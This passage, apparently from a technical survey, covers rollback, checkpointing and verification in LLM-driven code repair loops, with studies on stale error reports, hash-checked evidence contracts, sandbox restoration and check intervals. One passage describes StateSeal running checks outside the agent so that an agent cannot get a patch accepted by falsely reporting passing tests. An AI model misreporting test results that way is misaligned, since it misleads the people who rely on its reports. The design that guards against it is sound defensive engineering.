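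The cut-off can become outdated when the repair model changes. In the example, 12.9% of the states were wrong overall. Suppose a better model reduces this to 5%, but the scores within each group, wrong and correct, are distributed as before. Elkan's adjustment for this case amounts to multiplying the odds in each row by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. The share of wrong states at scores from 2 to 3 then falls from 30% to about 13%. That is below 20%, so the loop should now keep those states and roll back only above 3.

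### Thresholds in practice

Many systems use a default cut-off of 0.5, as SemGuard does for its line-by-line scores. In the formula, 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally harmful. The same cut-off can also give very different results with different models. Gao and colleagues had several models judge the same 2,700 revisions and accept those with a score of at least 0.5. Qwen2.5-14B accepted 71.1% of the revisions, and 4.0% of those were wrong. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B accepted 99.1%, and 29.8% of those were wrong.

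Gao and colleagues then adjusted the cut-offs so that each model accepted 70% of the revisions. Of the accepted revisions, 4.1% were wrong for Qwen and 24.0% for DeepSeek. Most of the gap therefore came from how well each model ranked the revisions, and only a small part came from the default cut-off.

Repeated code can distort a held-out test. The 2,700 revisions in the same data contained only 617 distinct combinations of task and code. When Gao and colleagues counted each combination once, the share of wrong code among the accepted 70% rose to 38.7% for Qwen and 47.2% for DeepSeek. Repeated copies of easy, correct programs had made both judges look much safer. A builder should keep all runs on one bug in the same part of the data and report results for distinct code states as well as for all revisions.

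A stricter confidence threshold can reduce the share of wrong patches but leave more cases without a patch. *ContractRL* (2026) describes a system that repairs faulty tool calls, the structured requests that a model sends to other software. With a threshold of 0.50, the system proposed a patch in 94.8% of cases, and 7.2% of those patches had the wrong meaning. With a threshold of 0.90, it proposed a patch in 40.5% of cases, and 1.7% of those were wrong.

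Per 1,000 cases, the stricter setting produces about 61 fewer wrong patches but also about 482 fewer correct ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong patch does at least about eight times as much harm as a missing correct one. The percentage of wrong patches alone would make the stricter setting look clearly better. *ContractRL* fixed these thresholds before scoring the held-out cases, so they weren't chosen for doing well on the test data.

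Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues faced the same trade-off in *Abstain and Validate* (2025) when deciding which machine-written patches to show developers at Google. They used one model call to predict which bugs the repair system could fix, and later checks to assess the patches. On 174 bugs reported by people, 11% of unfiltered patches passed the held-out test for the bug. Among the patches left after filtering, 35% passed with moderate settings and 53% with stricter settings, but the stricter settings left fewer bugs with a patch to show.

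Cambronero and colleagues note that the model's raw probabilities weren't necessarily calibrated. For patches, they tried a percentile cut-off, which accepts a fixed percentage of patches, starting with the highest-scoring. This protects against a new model giving systematically higher or lower scores, and it suits a team with a fixed amount of time for reviewing patches. In a repair loop, however, a rule that rejects the lowest-scoring 10% of states would keep rejecting 10% even if the model improved and only 2% were wrong.

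The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens to the rejected work. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a production system whose judge, in a benchmark, rejected 83 patches, 11 of which were acceptable. The developers accepted that loss because poor patches waste reviewers' time and could make engineers lose trust in the tool.

Rejecting a correct patch does little damage if an equivalent one is next in line, but it can turn a successful repair into a failure if no other candidate is correct. Measuring only how many wrong patches a filter catches would hide this difference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses a comparison across ten repair tools, which counted how often a tool's first-choice patch for a bug was correct. The count was 176 without a filter, 127 with the filter PATCH-SIM, and 185 with another filter, PRISM.

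The threshold for rolling back a repair loop should depend on how far back the loop goes. A false alarm discards one correct edit if the loop returns to the state just before that edit, but it discards the whole repair so far if the loop returns to the start. A loop that returns to the start should therefore require stronger evidence before it rolls back.

The number of rounds left also matters. The pipelines that VeruSteer builds on keep the current program when they reject an edit, but the rejected attempt still uses one of five rounds. If a pipeline wrongly rejects a repair in the first round, it has four more chances to find it again, but a repair wrongly rejected in the last round may be lost. In the constructed example, if *C*_rollback rose from 2 to 8 in the last round and *C*_keep stayed at 8, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

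## What to save at a checkpoint and what to discard after a rollback

The rollback target determines which files the loop restores, but the model also works from its prompt. In the earlier example, the third edit raised the Miri error count to four, and the loop rolled back. If the loop restores only the files, the prompt still contains those four error reports and anything the model concluded from them. The reports are now stale and can lead the model to break working code.

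### How old reports break correct programs

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in their experiment with saved programs, where every revision started from the same wrong or correct code. They used four kinds of evidence for the wrong programs and added a fifth, a stale trace, for the correct ones. The stale trace was the failure report from the wrong version of the same function, which the prompt presented as a report on the current code. The 7B and 14B models made 2,430 revisions in total.

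The table covers the correct programs, with 135 revisions per model in each row.

| Evidence in the prompt | 7B: broken | 14B: broken | 14B: code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trace | 5 | 4 (3.0%) | 47.4% |
| Neutral text of matching length | 2 | 17 (12.6%) | 77.8% |
| Stale trace | 12 | 34 (25.2%) | 81.5% |

For the 14B model, the difference between stale and current traces is 22.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 37.0) and remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.034). The interval is wide because the experiment had only 27 tasks, and the 34 failures came from 12 of them.

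Part of the damage doesn't depend on what the old report contains. Neutral text with no information about the task made the 14B model change the code almost as often as a stale trace did, and it broke 17 programs. But roughly 31% of the changes made with a stale trace broke the program, compared with about 16% with neutral text. The gap between the two conditions is 12.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 25.9), which wasn't significant after correction. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that stale traces are worse than current ones, but only suggestive evidence that they are worse than irrelevant text.

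The result for the 7B model is weaker. Stale traces broke 12 programs and current traces broke 5, but the difference isn't significant, and 10 of the 12 failures came from two tasks. Gao and colleagues don't conclude that larger models are more easily misled, because the difference between the two models wasn't significant after correction either. The experiment included no model larger than 14B, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in current frontier models.

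One task the 7B model failed was to write a Caesar cipher, which encrypts text by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The wrong version moved letters 12 places and the corrected version moved them 4. When the model received the corrected code with the failure report from the wrong version, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were right, but the corrected code hadn't produced those failures. The 14B model didn't make this mistake, although stale traces led it to break two other tasks in all five runs.

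### What to keep in the prompt

The coding assistant Cline has a "Restore Files" option that reverts the project's files but keeps the conversation, including any test results from the broken code. Cline's *Checkpoints* recommends this option when the conversation was productive but the code changes broke something. "Restore Files & Task" reverts the files and also deletes the messages after the checkpoint.

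Deleting everything has a cost too, because the model forgets why the loop rolled back and may write the same edit again. In Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment, loops without any history often made a change, undid it and made it again. A builder can avoid both problems by treating different kinds of information differently:

| Information in the prompt | After a rollback |
|---|---|
| Task description, test inputs and expected results | Keep, if the tests haven't changed |
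| Test results and error reports | Replace with results for the restored code |
| File contents and line numbers | Read again from the restored files |
| The model's explanation of the bug | Drop, or mark as unconfirmed |
| What the abandoned edit did and why it failed | Keep as a short note, marked as history |

For the half-length loop, the last row could be a note that an earlier attempt halved the range and returned 8 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of 20. The note identifies the mistake to avoid without implying that the restored code contains it. Gao and colleagues didn't test such notes, since their prompts presented every stale trace as current. The damage from neutral text is a reason to keep the notes short.

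Another approach is to save the conversation along with the files. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software agents, saves the agent's context and files after every turn and restores both together. This removes all information added to the context after the checkpoint, but it also brings back every assumption and plan the context held at that point. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a consistent snapshot can contain work that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. If the saved conversation already includes a plan to halve the loop's range, restoring it brings back that plan, even if the saved code is sound.

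### A contract for evidence and edits

Gao and colleagues propose a contract, meaning a set of rules that the software around the model enforces. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. If the contents change, the hash changes too, for all practical purposes. A repair loop following the contract works like this:

1. Run the test suite on the current code. Store the result with a hash of the code, a hash of the test suite and an identifier for the run.
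2. Before giving a result to the model, compare both hashes with the current code and suite. If either differs, reject the result or run the tests again.
3. Ask the model for exactly one of three actions. It can keep the code, supply a patch, or escalate, which means giving up on the edit and stating a reason.
4. If the model supplies a patch, apply it to a separate copy and run the gate, which is the set of checks that a patch must pass. If it passes, the patched copy becomes the current code and the new last-known-good checkpoint. If it fails, keep the current code or return to the checkpoint. A rejected patch or an unreadable response never overwrites the checkpoint.
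5. Before finishing, run the checks again on the exact code that the loop will return.

The hash of the test suite matters in loops that add tests during a repair. If the loop adds a test on [1, 2, 3] halfway through, an earlier passing result is no evidence that the code passes the new test, even if the code hasn't changed.

Hashes can also save work after a rollback. The restored code has the same hash as when the loop first tested it, so the loop can reuse the old report. Gao and colleagues stored their own evaluation results by task, suite and code hash for reuse. Reusing results is safe only if the tests give the same result every time and nothing else that affects them has changed.

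Whatever the model does, the contract prevents a report with the wrong hash from leading to an accepted edit, and a malformed response from erasing a checkpoint. Protecting the checkpoint would have saved the five programs that the 7B model broke by returning no code when given current traces.

Neither rule shows that an accepted patch is correct. Suppose the only test of `neighbour_products` uses [1, 2]. The half-length loop passes the gate, and its test result has the right hashes, so the repair process saves it as the last-known-good state. It also passes the final recheck, even though it can return the wrong sum for other inputs.

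After their experiments, Gao and colleagues built a reference implementation called StateSeal. It runs its checks outside the agent's own process, so an agent can't get a patch accepted by reporting that the tests passed. They also replayed the recorded edits to see which ones the rules would have stopped. Checking the hashes would have stopped all 12 of the 7B model's failures with stale traces and all 34 of the 14B model's. Also restricting the model to the three actions would have reduced the number of broken programs across all kinds of evidence from 19 to 2 for the 7B model and from 69 to 33 for the 14B model. The hash check could not stop those 33 failures because none involved a stale trace.

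The rule blocks every edit made from a mismatched report, good or bad, so its perfect score on stale traces follows almost directly. Gao and colleagues gave stale traces only to correct programs, so the replay can't measure how many useful repairs the rule would block. In a live loop, the software would fetch a current report and the model would try again, but current reports also led to a few broken programs. StateSeal passed all 35 of its tests with deliberately injected failures, but those tests check whether it follows the contract, not whether it improves repairs.

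### What a code checkpoint leaves out

A test result can depend on things that a hash of the code and tests doesn't cover, such as an installed package, the contents of a database or a program running in the background. If an agent starts a web server to try out an edit and the loop then rolls the edit back, the server may still be running the abandoned version from memory. If a test sends requests to that server, its result will reflect the abandoned code but be labelled with the hash of the restored code. A loop that compares only those hashes would accept the result as current.

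*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why a rollback has to restore both the files and the running processes in an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs commands. Restoring only the files leaves processes holding in memory file contents that are no longer on disk, and restoring only the processes leaves them working with files that have changed since the checkpoint.

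Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured in *Crab* how much this missing state matters when a sandbox crashes. They used SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks whose tests examine the whole sandbox. For each benchmark, they took 100 tasks that an agent had solved, replayed the recorded steps and crashed the sandbox once at a random point. They then restored different parts of the sandbox and checked whether the task still succeeded.

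| What the system restored | Terminal-Bench, Claude Code | Terminal-Bench, iFlow-cli | SWE-bench, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes (Crab) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring the conversation and files was enough every time for the ordinary code repair tasks in SWE-bench, which rarely start long-running processes and are judged mainly on the final patch. Many Terminal-Bench tasks need a background process to keep running, and restoring files couldn't restore that process.

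A crash stops every process, so the agent may notice that something is missing. But if a rollback restores only files, old processes keep running, and their results may look normal. Wu and colleagues' 100% for SWE-bench therefore doesn't show that restoring files is always enough after an abandoned edit.

Crab saves processes as well as files, but only when they have changed. It monitors programs' system calls to determine after each turn whether any lasting change has occurred. On SWE-bench, about a quarter of turns required saving files and almost none required saving processes. In 2,063 Terminal-Bench turns that Wu and colleagues labelled by hand, Crab never missed a change. It sometimes saved files unnecessarily, for example after a turn that wrote a file and then deleted it.

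DeltaBox saves files and process memory together and records only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. On a SWE-bench workload, saving took about 11 milliseconds and happened while the system waited for the model's next response. A rollback took about 2 milliseconds on average. Dong and colleagues also use DeltaBox to isolate tests. It saves a checkpoint before the tests run, records the result and then restores the checkpoint, so caches and temporary files from the tests can't affect later steps. DeltaBox doesn't save files outside the task repository, so a package installed elsewhere could survive a rollback.

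A simpler solution is to forbid state that is hard to save. SPROUT bans background processes and runs each command to completion, so all state that lasts between turns is on disk. It can then restore a checkpoint by starting a fresh virtual machine from the saved files. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets similar conditions for rebuilding a sandbox. Each action must run as a new process, later actions mustn't depend on open connections or live sessions, and lasting changes must stay in designated directories. If a task breaks these conditions, the system keeps the sandbox running instead of rebuilding it. A loop that only edits Rust files and runs Miri and `cargo test` can usually meet these conditions easily.

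### Actions that a rollback can't undo

Rolling back a sandbox cannot undo messages it has already sent. Dong and colleagues note that a system can safely repeat some remote operations after a rollback, such as downloading a package. A database write is harder to handle, because the remote service may be able to cancel it as part of a transaction, or the agent may have to send a second operation that reverses it. The system can also hold outgoing operations until it has decided to keep the result. A repair loop could, for example, wait until the final checks pass before opening a pull request or changing a shared database.

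*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song et al., 2026) gives an example of what goes wrong when an agent forgets such an action. An agent has to buy one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or also buy from L.

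In their solution, trusted software records external actions in a log that the agent can't change and a rollback doesn't erase. When the restored agent asks for approval again, the software recognises the repeated action and reuses the earlier approval. Before a rollback or similar change is allowed, an algorithm either finds every way the task could still finish without breaking its rules or proves that there are none.

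Besides a log of past actions, the software needs a record of which new requests refer to which old actions. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with identical calls, actions and authorisations can require opposite decisions if those links differ. For example, the text of the request "approve purchase" doesn't show whether it means the original laptop or a second one. A repair agent that posts comments or publishes packages needs the same kind of link, such as a fixed identifier for each intended action, so that a retry after a rollback doesn't repeat an action already carried out.

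### What current coding tools restore

The word "checkpoint" means quite different things in current coding tools, as shown in the official documentation for VS Code (*Review and revert agent changes*), Cline, Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and Replit, an online development platform.

| Tool | Files it restores | Conversation | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Affected files in the workspace | Removes later turns | Effects of terminal commands, network requests and deployments |
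| Claude Code | Files changed with its own editing tools | User chooses code, conversation or both | Files changed by shell commands, and most edits by subagents |
| Cline | All project files, including those outside Git | User chooses files, conversation or both | Anything outside the project's files |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Files that Copilot changed | Always rewinds, with or without the files | Files over 10 MB, and turns that changed more than 500 files |
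| Replit | Project files, installed packages and settings | Returns to the checkpoint | The production database |

Replit can also restore the development database, but its documentation is inconsistent about whether this happens by default. The checkpoint page describes database restoration as an option the user has to select, while the data recovery page describes the database as rolling back together with the code. Anyone relying on this should check the setting before rolling back.

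Claude Code's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which covers agents that developers build themselves, describes checkpoints that track only edits made with the Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools. If a repair loop runs `cargo fix`, which applies the Rust compiler's suggested changes, the checkpoint doesn't track those edits. A rollback could then leave the project with some restored files and some newer ones, a combination that the loop has never tested.

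A loop can detect this by storing a hash of the whole project at each checkpoint and comparing it with the project's hash after a rollback. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, compares tool outputs and database values as well as hashes with the saved ones after restoring a checkpoint, and lets the model act only once they match.

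## How often to check, and what checking costs

A repair loop could save and check the code after every edit, but the checks may then take more time than the mistakes would. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that developers often settle such questions by rule of thumb. A better answer has to weigh four costs:

- Running a check takes time whether or not it finds anything.
- Saving a state takes time at every checkpoint.
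- Redoing lost work takes time after an error, usually more if the last checkpoint is further back.
- A false alarm takes time when nothing is wrong, because the loop discards good edits or the model hunts for a fault that doesn't exist.

Saving is usually the quickest of these, at about 11 milliseconds in DeltaBox. The time a check takes varies far more. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a system that tries to prove programs correct and allows 30 seconds per attempt with one verifier, Dafny, and 90 seconds with another, Nagini. These limits keep checks short, but the system reports a timeout to the model as a failure to verify, so a correct program with a slow proof causes a false alarm.

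### A first-order model

Suppose a check takes *c* seconds, a step takes *s* seconds, and each step introduces an error with a small probability *p*. The loop checks the code every *k* steps. If the check passes, the loop saves the state; otherwise, it returns to the last saved state and redoes all *k* steps.

Spread over the group, the check costs *c*/*k* per step. The group contains an error with a probability of about *kp*, and redoing it costs *ks*, so the expected cost of redoing work is *pks* per step. The total overhead per step is therefore about

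$$\frac{c}{k} + pks.$$

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

$$k^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{c}{ps}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, *c* is 60 seconds, *s* is 30 seconds and *p* is 0.02, so the best interval is √(60/0.6) = 10 steps. The times in the table are in seconds per step and exclude the 30 seconds for the step itself.

| Steps between checks | Checking | Redoing work | Total | Exact total |
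|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.6 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 3 | 12 | 15 | 19.4 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 30 | 31.2 | 55.7 |

Checking after every step has five times the total overhead of checking after every tenth. Near the best interval, though, the overhead changes slowly, and checking twice or half as often raises it by only a quarter. A rough estimate of *p* is good enough because the formula takes a square root, so an estimate off by a factor of four only doubles or halves the interval.

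The last column uses a formula from Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, who worked out the expected cost for language model agents. In the notation above, the time for *n* steps, including the steps themselves, is

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(ks + c)\,(1-p)^{-k}.$$

The last factor is the average number of attempts needed to complete *k* steps without an error. The first-order model leaves out the chance that a redone group fails again, so it underestimates the work that long intervals require. The exact best interval in the example is 9 steps.

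Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps in which the model got about 5% of steps wrong. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps' worth of work. Of the intervals they tried, those requiring the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted from separate calibration runs. A program that always recognised a wrong result did the checking, so the experiment supports the formula where its assumptions hold but doesn't show how well it works with fallible checks.

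A builder can estimate *p* from the damage rate. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with current test traces, the smaller model broke about 4% of correct programs, and in Wang-Lin and colleagues' experiment, Gemini's small edits broke 29%. With the same *c* and *s*, the exact formula gives a best interval of 6 steps at the 4% rate and 2 steps at the 29% rate.

The same formula can account for saving states and for false alarms. Let *v* be the time it takes to save a state, *f* the chance that a check rejects sound code, and *A* the time the loop then spends looking for a fault that isn't there. With these included, a check takes roughly *c* + *v* + *fA* on average. If 5% of checks on sound code raise a false alarm and each false alarm wastes ten minutes, the average check takes 30 seconds longer, and the best interval rises from 10 steps to about 12. If the loop also discards and redoes the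 *k* sound steps, that adds about *fs* per step at any interval.

The model rests on four assumptions:

- The check catches every error. In practice, a missed error ends up in the saved state, and later rollbacks restore it.
- Every step is equally likely to go wrong.
- Redoing a step costs as much as doing it the first time.
- A check costs the same however many steps it covers. This is roughly true of a test suite, but a model that reviews every edit takes longer when there are more edits. Zhao and colleagues show that if the price of a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, checking after every step is cheapest.

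### Where the square root comes from

The rule is older than language models. Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), wanted to know how often a long computing job should save its progress in case of a failure. If saving takes *T*ₛ and failures occur on average *T*_f apart, the best interval between saves is about

$$\sqrt{2\,T_s\,T_f}.$$

At a computer centre Young knew, saving a job's progress took 15 seconds and failures were nearly 15 hours apart, so a job should have saved about every 21 minutes.

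The extra factor of 2 comes from Young's assumption that people notice a failure at once. Such a failure happens, on average, halfway through an interval, so it destroys half of the interval's work. A wrong edit that stays hidden until the next check can spoil the whole interval. If the loop in the example noticed errors immediately, its best interval would be 14 steps instead of 10.

Young also remarked that failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't, but the 1974 model treats failures as random. Failures probably cluster in repair loops too, since an LLM that has misdiagnosed a bug is likely to get the next edit wrong as well.

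Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied a case closer to a plausible but wrong edit. In high-performance computing, a flipped bit can corrupt a calculation without stopping it, and the error stays hidden until a verification finds it. Any state saved in the meantime is corrupt too. They propose verifying the state immediately before certain saves, so there is always a correct saved state to return to.

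They also worked out when to save more often than verify. If saving takes 6 seconds and verifying takes 100, it is best to verify at every third save. If saving takes 60 seconds and verifying takes 300, it is best to verify at every second save. Saving source files takes so little time that a repair loop can save after every edit and verify much less often.

With a saved state for every edit, the loop can search for the latest sound state when a check fails, instead of discarding the whole group. Aupy and colleagues suggest a binary search, which tests the middle state and then keeps halving the range. For a group of ten steps, this takes 3.4 checks on average, or 204 seconds in the example. It preserves an average of 4.5 good steps, but redoing them would take only 135 seconds, so the search is slower. It becomes worthwhile when a step takes more than about 45 seconds, or when the loop has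 to identify the wrong edit so that it can warn the model.

Keeping only the newest few saves is risky. Aupy and colleagues modelled a ten-day job that kept its last three saves and discovered errors after a delay. With a save about every 100 minutes, the risk of having no sound save left when an error was discovered was about 1 in 2,600. When each save took less time, the best interval fell to less than 35 minutes, and the risk rose to 1 in 2 because the three saves covered a much shorter period. A repair loop should keep all its code states, since a semantic check may expose a mistake many edits later.

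### Recovering is not replaying

Unlike a scientific program, which repeats the same calculations when it restarts from a saved state, a language model may do something entirely different. The assumption that redoing work takes the same resources as the original attempt therefore needs testing.

In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time a checkpoint saves when a coding agent recovers from a crash. They used 12 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and an agent running GPT-5.4. Each run had only three or four steps, but each step was a long turn, and the first averaged about 25 tool calls. At an early and a late point in each run, they compared saving a checkpoint with not saving one. They crashed both versions at the same later step and had the agent finish the task from its latest saved state. With repetitions, this gave 53 pairs, or 106 recovery branches.

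The table covers the 10 tasks the agent solved, and the time saved is net of the 4.4 seconds it took to create a checkpoint.

| Comparison | Original work protected | Time saved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, instead of starting over | 156.5 s | 100.0 s | 72.4 to 131.1 s |
| Second checkpoint, one step later | 41.8 s | −1.1 s | −9.5 to 8.4 s |

Under the first-order model, the second checkpoint should have saved about 42 seconds, but it saved nothing measurable. Akewar and Ranjan explain that recovery is "a re-derivation rather than a replay". The agent starts from the restored files and notes and works out what to do next instead of repeating its recorded actions, which took about 100 seconds from either checkpoint. The original runs had needed only about 15 more seconds after their second step, yet recovering from that point took 103 seconds on average.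 The agent probably spent most of that time understanding the situation again, which an extra checkpoint can't prevent.

The best interval would be different if every recovery took the same time, however many steps it covered. If that time were 100 seconds, recovery in the earlier example would add 0.02 × 100 = 2 seconds per step at any interval. The loop would then save time by checking as rarely as possible, at least until mistakes began to build on each other and became harder to undo.

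These runs were too short to show whether the work needed for recovery stays constant in a long repair. The first step contained 73.9% of the original work, so a second checkpoint could save little more. Akewar and Ranjan expect later checkpoints to matter more in jobs with several stages that each take a lot of work, such as multi-stage builds. The study also covered only one agent and three Python projects.

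The failures were also crashes, not wrong edits. The latest checkpoint is safe to restore after a crash, so only the time it saves matters. After a wrong edit, that checkpoint may contain the mistake, and the loop may need an older one. The result therefore isn't a reason to save only one checkpoint in a repair loop, particularly when each one takes so few resources.

The study also found that the more tool calls a step contained, the more time the first checkpoint saved (a rank correlation of 0.85 across 10 tasks). The agent's own ratings of each step's importance correlated negatively with the time saved (−0.58), although that could be chance in such a small sample. To decide when to save, a builder should probably try counting tool calls before asking the model which steps were worth saving.

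### Checking more often when a run goes badly

The assumption that every step is equally risky is also doubtful. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.2 monitor that inspected a GPT-5-mini agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it advice. A step is a single action, such as running a command. The paper divided the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite by whether the agent had solved them without a monitor.

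| Tasks | Solved, inspected every 3 steps | Solved, inspected every 15 steps | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 that the agent had failed alone | 23.87% | 14.19% | 0.70 million, falling to 0.49 million |
| 145 that the agent had solved alone | At least 88.28% | At least 88.28% | 0.45 million, falling to 0.30 million |

With frequent checks, the agent solved 15 more of the difficult tasks, but on the others the checks mostly just used more tokens. The monitor was a stronger model than the agent, so some of the gain may come from its advice on how to solve the task rather than from catching mistakes early.

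A task's group isn't known in advance, so *Cadence* starts with a short interval and lengthens it by a fixed amount, up to a limit, whenever an inspection finds at most minor problems. If the monitor finds a serious problem, it discards the agent's proposed action and returns to the short interval. On the agent framework used in the table, *Cadence* used 1.03 million tokens per task, compared with 1.47 million for the leading earlier monitor, and solved more tasks than any other monitor tested.

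The schedule depends on the monitor detecting trouble. If an agent introduces the half-length loop and then makes steady progress elsewhere, the monitor will detect no problem, so inspections will become less frequent while the wrong sum stays in the code.

AkiraRust also varies when it checks, running the full semantic check only when the incorrectness score is stable. Jiang and colleagues compared its repair times with RustBrain's. The table gives the times in seconds with GPT-5.

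| Type of error | RustBrain | AkiraRust | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid values | 255 | 52 | 4.9 |
| Panics (controlled crashes) | 309 | 89 | 3.5 |
| Misaligned pointers | 207 | 90 | 2.3 |
| Function pointers | 160 | 71 | 2.3 |
| Data races | 294 | 147 | 2.0 |
| Borrowing | 243 | 130 | 1.9 |
| Pointer provenance | 183 | 107 | 1.7 |
| Stacked borrows (aliasing rules) | 254 | 191 | 1.3 |
| Dangling pointers | 85 | 65 | 1.3 |
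| Function calls | 151 | 151 | 1.0 |
| Allocation | 40 | 63 | 0.6 |

The paper reports an average speed-up of 2.2, but its printed averages don't match the rows. A plain average of the rows gives 198 seconds for RustBrain and 105 for AkiraRust, a speed-up of 1.9.

RustBrain repaired allocation errors faster than any other type, and AkiraRust took 23 seconds longer on them. Jiang and colleagues say that AkiraRust's monitoring leads to slightly more agent calls on simple repairs. That makes sense, because a short repair has little work to protect but is still monitored. The pattern is loose, though. AkiraRust was faster on dangling pointers, which are also quick to repair, and no faster on function calls, which take much longer. Jiang and colleagues also say that AkiraRust beats RustBrain with all three models tested, but this is true only of the averages. With AkiraRust, all three models were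 slower on allocation errors, and one was also slower on three other error types.

These times don't show how much time the delayed semantic check saves. AkiraRust also chooses its agents differently from RustBrain and switches between quick answers and step-by-step reasoning, and either change could explain the difference in times. A fair test would run AkiraRust twice, once with its usual trigger and once with the semantic check after every edit, but Jiang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

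### Making each check cheaper

The other way to cut the overhead is to lower *c*. Kim and colleagues, who found agents overwriting correct patches, propose saving any edit that passes the tests so later edits can't destroy it. In the simplest version, the agent runs the tests for the bug after every edit to a relevant file. They estimate, but did not measure, that this could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40, depending on how many edits the agent makes and how long the tests take. Their proposal uses the benchmark's own tests for the bug, whereas an agent fixing a new bug may first have to write such tests.

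To reduce computation, Kim and colleagues suggest a lightweight first filter to select which edits get a full test run. It could compare each edit with earlier ones, or use a small trained model to predict whether the edit is an improvement. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) similarly checks only selected actions, because generating and scoring alternatives at every step adds computation throughout the run.

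Suppose a filter takes 2 seconds per edit and sends one edit in ten to a 60-second test suite. Checking then averages 2 + 6 = 8 seconds per edit, far less than the 60 seconds needed to run the suite on every edit. But running the suite after every tenth edit, without a filter, averages only 6 seconds. The filter is therefore worthwhile only if the edits it selects are clearly more informative than every tenth one. A filter that selects mainly large edits would do badly on the half-length loop, which changes a single expression. Kim and colleagues tested neither of the filters they suggest.

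Some checks are unnecessary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, examined 1,200 runs of Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent. They found that the agents reran identical tests on an unchanged patch in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. These reruns accounted for up to 5.4% of a task's cost. In one run, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and hit the same module error each time.

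Hu and colleagues trace these repeats to three causes. The agent may not know how to run the project's tests, it may have lost part of the output, or it may be stuck on a diagnosis and rerun the tests instead of making progress. A loop that stores results by code hash can return the old result, and if it stores the full output, the agent can also recover whatever it lost. The proof system described earlier reuses results for identical programs, so resubmitting one uses a turn but doesn't trigger another verification. Caching won't help an agent that doesn't know the right test command, so the loop should supply it in the prompt.

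### Capping the number of rounds

A repair loop also needs a limit on the number of attempts. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six workflows using three low-cost models, with up to ten repair rounds in which the model revised its work after a failed check. The table shows how much each round raised the share of completed tasks relative to the previous round, averaged over the models.

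| Workflow | Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model calls | Writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | Writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
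| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests only as feedback | Writing code | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Most of the gains came in the first three or four rounds, and almost none after the fifth to seventh. One version of OpenCodeInterpreter had a huge first gain mainly because it started poorly, as it hadn't seen the tests before its first attempt. Kiecker and colleagues found that the curves for one workflow had similar shapes with all three models, and concluded that the feedback and loop design matter more than the model.

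Late rounds also take many attempts for each extra task they complete. If 80 of 100 tasks are complete and the next round raises that number by 1%, the round completes 0.8 of a task on average. It has to run on all 20 unfinished tasks, so each extra success takes 25 attempts.

Extra rounds, like extra variants of a repair, also give wrong patches more chances to pass a weak test. Kiecker and colleagues count a task as complete when it passes the automated checks, so some of the late gains in the table may come from wrong patches.

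Three or four rounds is a sensible default, but the study doesn't establish it as a general limit. It used cheap models, ran most configurations only once, and included no workflows that repaired an existing bug. The first workflow in the table still gained 5.9% in round 5. A builder can plot the same curve for a sample of held-out bugs and cap the number of rounds where it flattens.

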